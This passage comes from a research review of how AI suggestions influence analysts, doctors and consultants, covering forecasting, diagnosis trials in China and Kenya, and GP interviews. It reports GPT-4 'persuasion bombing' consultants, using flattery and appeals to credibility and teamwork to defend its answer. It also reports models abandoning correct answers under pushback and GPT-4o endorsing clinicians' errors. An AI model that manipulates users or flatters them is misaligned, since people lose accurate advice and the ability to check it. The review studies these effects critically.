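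| Every data vendor's product changed at about the same time | The same analysis for reports citing Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ | No significant change |

They also trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to forecast earnings using the signs in each report, the company's past results and other analysts' recent forecasts. Its accuracy did not fall significantly for reports citing FactSet after the launch, even among the busy analysts whose own accuracy fell. The researchers conclude that the information was still good and that people had failed to process it. However, other analysts' recent forecasts may have been enough for a decent prediction, so the program's accuracy could have held up even if the reports had become less informative.

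A bigger problem is that analysts chose when to use FactSet. The share of reports citing it rose from about 25 to 50 percent, so the later reports may differ from the earlier ones in other ways. If busy analysts began using Mercury for the companies they had the least time to study, those forecasts would have been poor anyway, but the method would attribute the errors to the AI.

To address this, Xue and colleagues repeated the analysis by analyst instead of by report. They compared analysts who used FactSet with those who did not, leaving out any who had switched, and got similar results. This removes the choice between reports, but the two groups of analysts still differed. Even before the launch, FactSet's users tended to follow more companies and work at smaller brokerages, and something else may have hurt their forecasts in 2024.

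The evidence that the launch made reports richer is fairly strong, because the counts were stable beforehand and rose soon afterwards. The evidence that it made forecasts worse is weaker, and the evidence that overload was the reason is weaker still. Xue and colleagues describe their estimates as associations that plausibly reflect a causal effect. They also cite research on Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT, which suggested that access to ChatGPT had made analysts more accurate. They suggest that ChatGPT mainly saves time on routine work, while Mercury gives analysts more to read.

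None of this directly tests anchoring. To do that, the researchers would need to know what output each analyst got from Mercury and what the analyst believed beforehand.

### Notes that a classifier could not tell apart

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for anchoring more directly, in what doctors wrote about their patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, they randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to three groups. Before seeing a specialist, one group talked to a chatbot called PreA for about three and a half minutes, a second did so with help from staff, and a third did not use it. PreA took the patient's history, considered one to three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, and wrote a report for the specialist.

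The doctors read the AI's report before they met the patient, spending an average of 15 seconds on it. Their consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes when patients had not used it. Doctors in such a hurry might well anchor on a diagnosis they have just read.

Tao and colleagues checked whether doctors had copied from the reports or picked up the chatbot's habits, either of which should have left a detectable pattern in their notes. They took 876 of the notes, 576 from the two PreA groups and 300 from the other group. They trained a classifier on two thirds of these to recognise which came from the PreA groups, then tested it on the rest.

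It did no better than chance. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its "PreA" labels that were right with the share of PreA notes it found, was 0.57. Labelling the notes by coin toss would give the same score. Coin tosses would correctly label half of the PreA notes, and about 66 percent of the resulting "PreA" labels would be right, because about 66 percent of the notes came from the PreA groups.

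Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. It counts against widespread copying, but the trial's design made copying difficult because doctors read the report on the patient's phone and could not paste it into their notes.

The test is much less informative about anchoring, because a classifier relies on features that many notes share. Suppose PreA's report leads a doctor to diagnose one patient with gastritis instead of an ulcer, and another with an ulcer instead of gastritis. The two notes would still contain one case of each, so the classifier would have nothing to detect, even if both diagnoses were wrong.

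The test could also have missed changes that did show up in the notes. If the reports changed one PreA note in ten, and the classifier recognised all of those notes and guessed the rest, its F1 score would rise only from 0.57 to about 0.61. With roughly 290 test notes, the researchers would miss a rise that small more often than they would detect it. The same doctors also saw patients from all three groups, so anything they learned from PreA's reports could have affected their other notes.

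Tao and colleagues separately compared the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes and found no significant differences. But the number of diagnoses would stay the same if a report led a doctor to replace one diagnosis with another.

Other results from the trial are compatible with PreA having had a substantial influence on doctors. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the doctors' in 67 percent of the cases that the researchers compared, and in most of the rest the doctor had recorded no diagnosis. When doctors did record one, it agreed with PreA's more than 90 percent of the time. In a survey, 63 of the 111 doctors said both that PreA was useful for their decisions and that its diagnostic suggestions were among its most valuable features.

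High agreement does not prove anchoring either, since PreA and the doctor may often have been right independently. Tao and colleagues could have allowed for this, as Cusacovich and colleagues did in the Spanish trial, by having the third group use PreA too and withholding that group's reports from the doctors. They could then have compared agreement between the groups to measure how much the reports influenced the diagnoses.

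### What clinicians in Kenya did with new suggestions

Clinicians' records from Kenya show what they wrote before and after seeing a model's advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between July and September 2024. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who are not doctors but can diagnose and prescribe. After entering notes on a patient, they could click a button to get comments from GPT-4o, and they did so in 47 percent of consultations.

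A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and judged that GPT-4o's output contained at least some new diagnostic insight in 94 percent of them. For example, a clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman. GPT-4o flagged possible anaemia based on her blood results, and the clinician added this to the notes.

However, clinicians left their notes unchanged after the advice in 62 percent of consultations, made minor changes in 24 percent and major changes in 13 percent. They revised their list of possible diagnoses in only 184 consultations, about one in eight.

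This resembles the reluctance of the veterinary radiologists who had recorded their own findings first, but it is not clear evidence of bias. A model that writes several paragraphs about a case will nearly always mention something new, and much of it may not matter. The anaemia was an additional condition, not a rival explanation for the runny nose. Clinicians may also have rejected suggestions for reasons they did not write down. In a parallel study, they said they had lost confidence in the tool when its advice did not fit local conditions, such as when it suggested a drug they could not get.

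The safety results are more worrying. The reviewers found a possible risk to the patient in 37 percent of the clinicians' original notes. In 118 consultations, GPT-4o's advice led the clinician to remove or reduce the risk. In another 362, the clinician did not act on helpful advice. By these counts, clinicians acted on about 25 percent of the helpful advice about risks, though the paper reports 22 percent. GPT-4o gave potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations, and the reviewers judged that clinicians followed it at least partly in 67, or 58 percent.

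Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, but the gap between 58 and 25 percent may partly reflect a reluctance to change the plan. When they audited the most serious cases, they found that GPT-4o had usually failed to flag a problem, for instance by endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice meant changing the plan.

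The harm in those cases comes from a model repeating a person's mistake, as GPT-4 often repeated doctors' diagnoses in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Clinicians who read that GPT-4o agrees with them may also become less likely to reconsider. In other cases, clinicians adopted a new mistake, such as prescribing an antibiotic the patient should not have had.

Since nobody randomised the advice, the study cannot show how often clinicians would have corrected their notes without it. They may also have clicked the button more often for difficult patients. If the clinics had hidden GPT-4o's comments after a random half of the clicks, the researchers could have compared clinicians' revisions with and without them. Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful advice led to a bad outcome for a patient.

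### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Unlike the Kenyan clinicians, who could ignore the advice but did not argue with it, consultants at Boston Consulting Group argued with GPT-4 in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers analysed 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's work. The participants were professionals, but they worked on an invented case, in which they had to analyse a company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment.

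The researchers describe three stages in GPT-4's replies. When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 added statistics and other information to support it. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more transparent, but kept its conclusion. If they still objected, it combined more kinds of appeal, for example to its own credibility and to the consultants' sense that they and GPT-4 were a team. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

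In *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, Stackpole (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. The figures may differ because the smaller one covers only the consultants who challenged the model.

A consultant who hopes to expose a mistake by asking GPT-4 to justify its answer gets more arguments for the same answer, and may take them for new evidence. But a good adviser would also defend a sound recommendation when asked to justify it. To show that GPT-4's persistence was harmful, researchers would need to compare how it responded when it was right and when it was wrong. Stephen Downes, who comments on research about learning and technology, doubts that the task had a single correct answer.

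The transcripts also don't show how far GPT-4's replies changed anyone's mind. A consultant who kept the original recommendation may have found it convincing, grown tired of arguing or agreed with it from the start. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of the consultant's own view before and after each reply.

As Downes points out, the study used the 2023 version of GPT-4. Later tests often found the opposite behaviour. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always gave up a correct diagnosis when Lopez and colleagues argued for a wrong one. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models adopted the challenger's answer 56 percent of the time on average after a fully argued rebuttal, and 85 percent after one kind of casual rebuttal.

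The wording of the challenge matters. In the same tests, GPT-4o-mini adopted the challenger's answer 38 percent of the time when the rebuttal included full reasoning, but 4 percent of the time when it gave a different answer without reasoning. The consultants often asked for clarification or justification, which gives a model no other answer to adopt. This and the difference in models may help explain why GPT-4 kept to its answers.

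When someone questions a model, it may therefore defend its answer stubbornly or abandon it quickly, and neither response is much evidence of whether the answer was right. Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and using a separate model to criticise the first one's output. Checking outside the chat at least gives people evidence the model did not choose, but it does not guarantee that they will catch errors. The freelancers in the web research experiment by Recchia and colleagues also checked elsewhere and still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

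### How doctors describe guarding against influence

Doctors who regularly use these tools have their own ways of resisting them. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice in south-western Germany between March and June 2026. Fifteen of them used AI at least several times a week, most often to suggest possible diagnoses.

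Several said they formed their own view first, then asked a chatbot what they had missed or whether it agreed. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Fourteen stressed that the decision remained theirs. Twelve said they compared the chatbot's answers with guidelines or other standard references.

These habits are sensible, but the interviews cannot show whether the doctors keep to them or whether the habits work. People cannot measure their own anchoring, because a doctor who reads a chatbot's list and settles on pneumonia cannot observe what they would have concluded without it. Tversky and Kahneman could measure the effect of the wheel of fortune because they compared the estimates of people who had seen different numbers.

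Making the final decision doesn't protect a doctor from anchoring either. The people who watched the wheel made their own estimates, and it still influenced them. If Mussweiler and colleagues are right that an anchor works by bringing to mind knowledge that agrees with it, its influence will feel like ordinary reasoning. Someone can sincerely report having judged a suggestion independently even though it determined which facts they thought of.

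The trainees did not describe automation bias or sycophancy as a major problem, though three of the 17 recalled cases in which a chatbot had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. They could report only the occasions they had noticed, so neither finding can be used to estimate how common the problem is. Dreher and colleagues also warn that trainees may have given the answers they thought a responsible doctor should give. Of the 48 trainees the researchers contacted, only 17 took part, and some of them knew the researchers.

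The interviews are more useful for showing where the habits might fail. Nine trainees used AI to check a view they had already formed. One of them had usually thought about the case beforehand and "really just" wanted confirmation. If the doctor's question names the suspected diagnosis, the chatbot may simply repeat it. One trainee said that a leading question gets the answer that fits it best, which is not always the right one. Nine mentioned a false sense of security, for example when the chatbot suggested the same idea they had.

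Checking also depends on what the doctor already knows. One trainee said they need a certain amount of knowledge to notice that an answer is wrong. So doctors are least able to catch a mistake in the cases where they most want help. Several thought that general practitioners were especially likely to miss errors because they often work alone, whereas in a hospital they could call a senior colleague.

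Researchers could use written records to answer some of the questions that the interviews leave open. If trainees noted their diagnosis before opening the chatbot and kept the conversation, researchers could see whether the trainees had formed their own view first, whether they had given it away in the prompt and how often they changed it. To judge whether the changes were justified, researchers would also need to know what was wrong with the patient.
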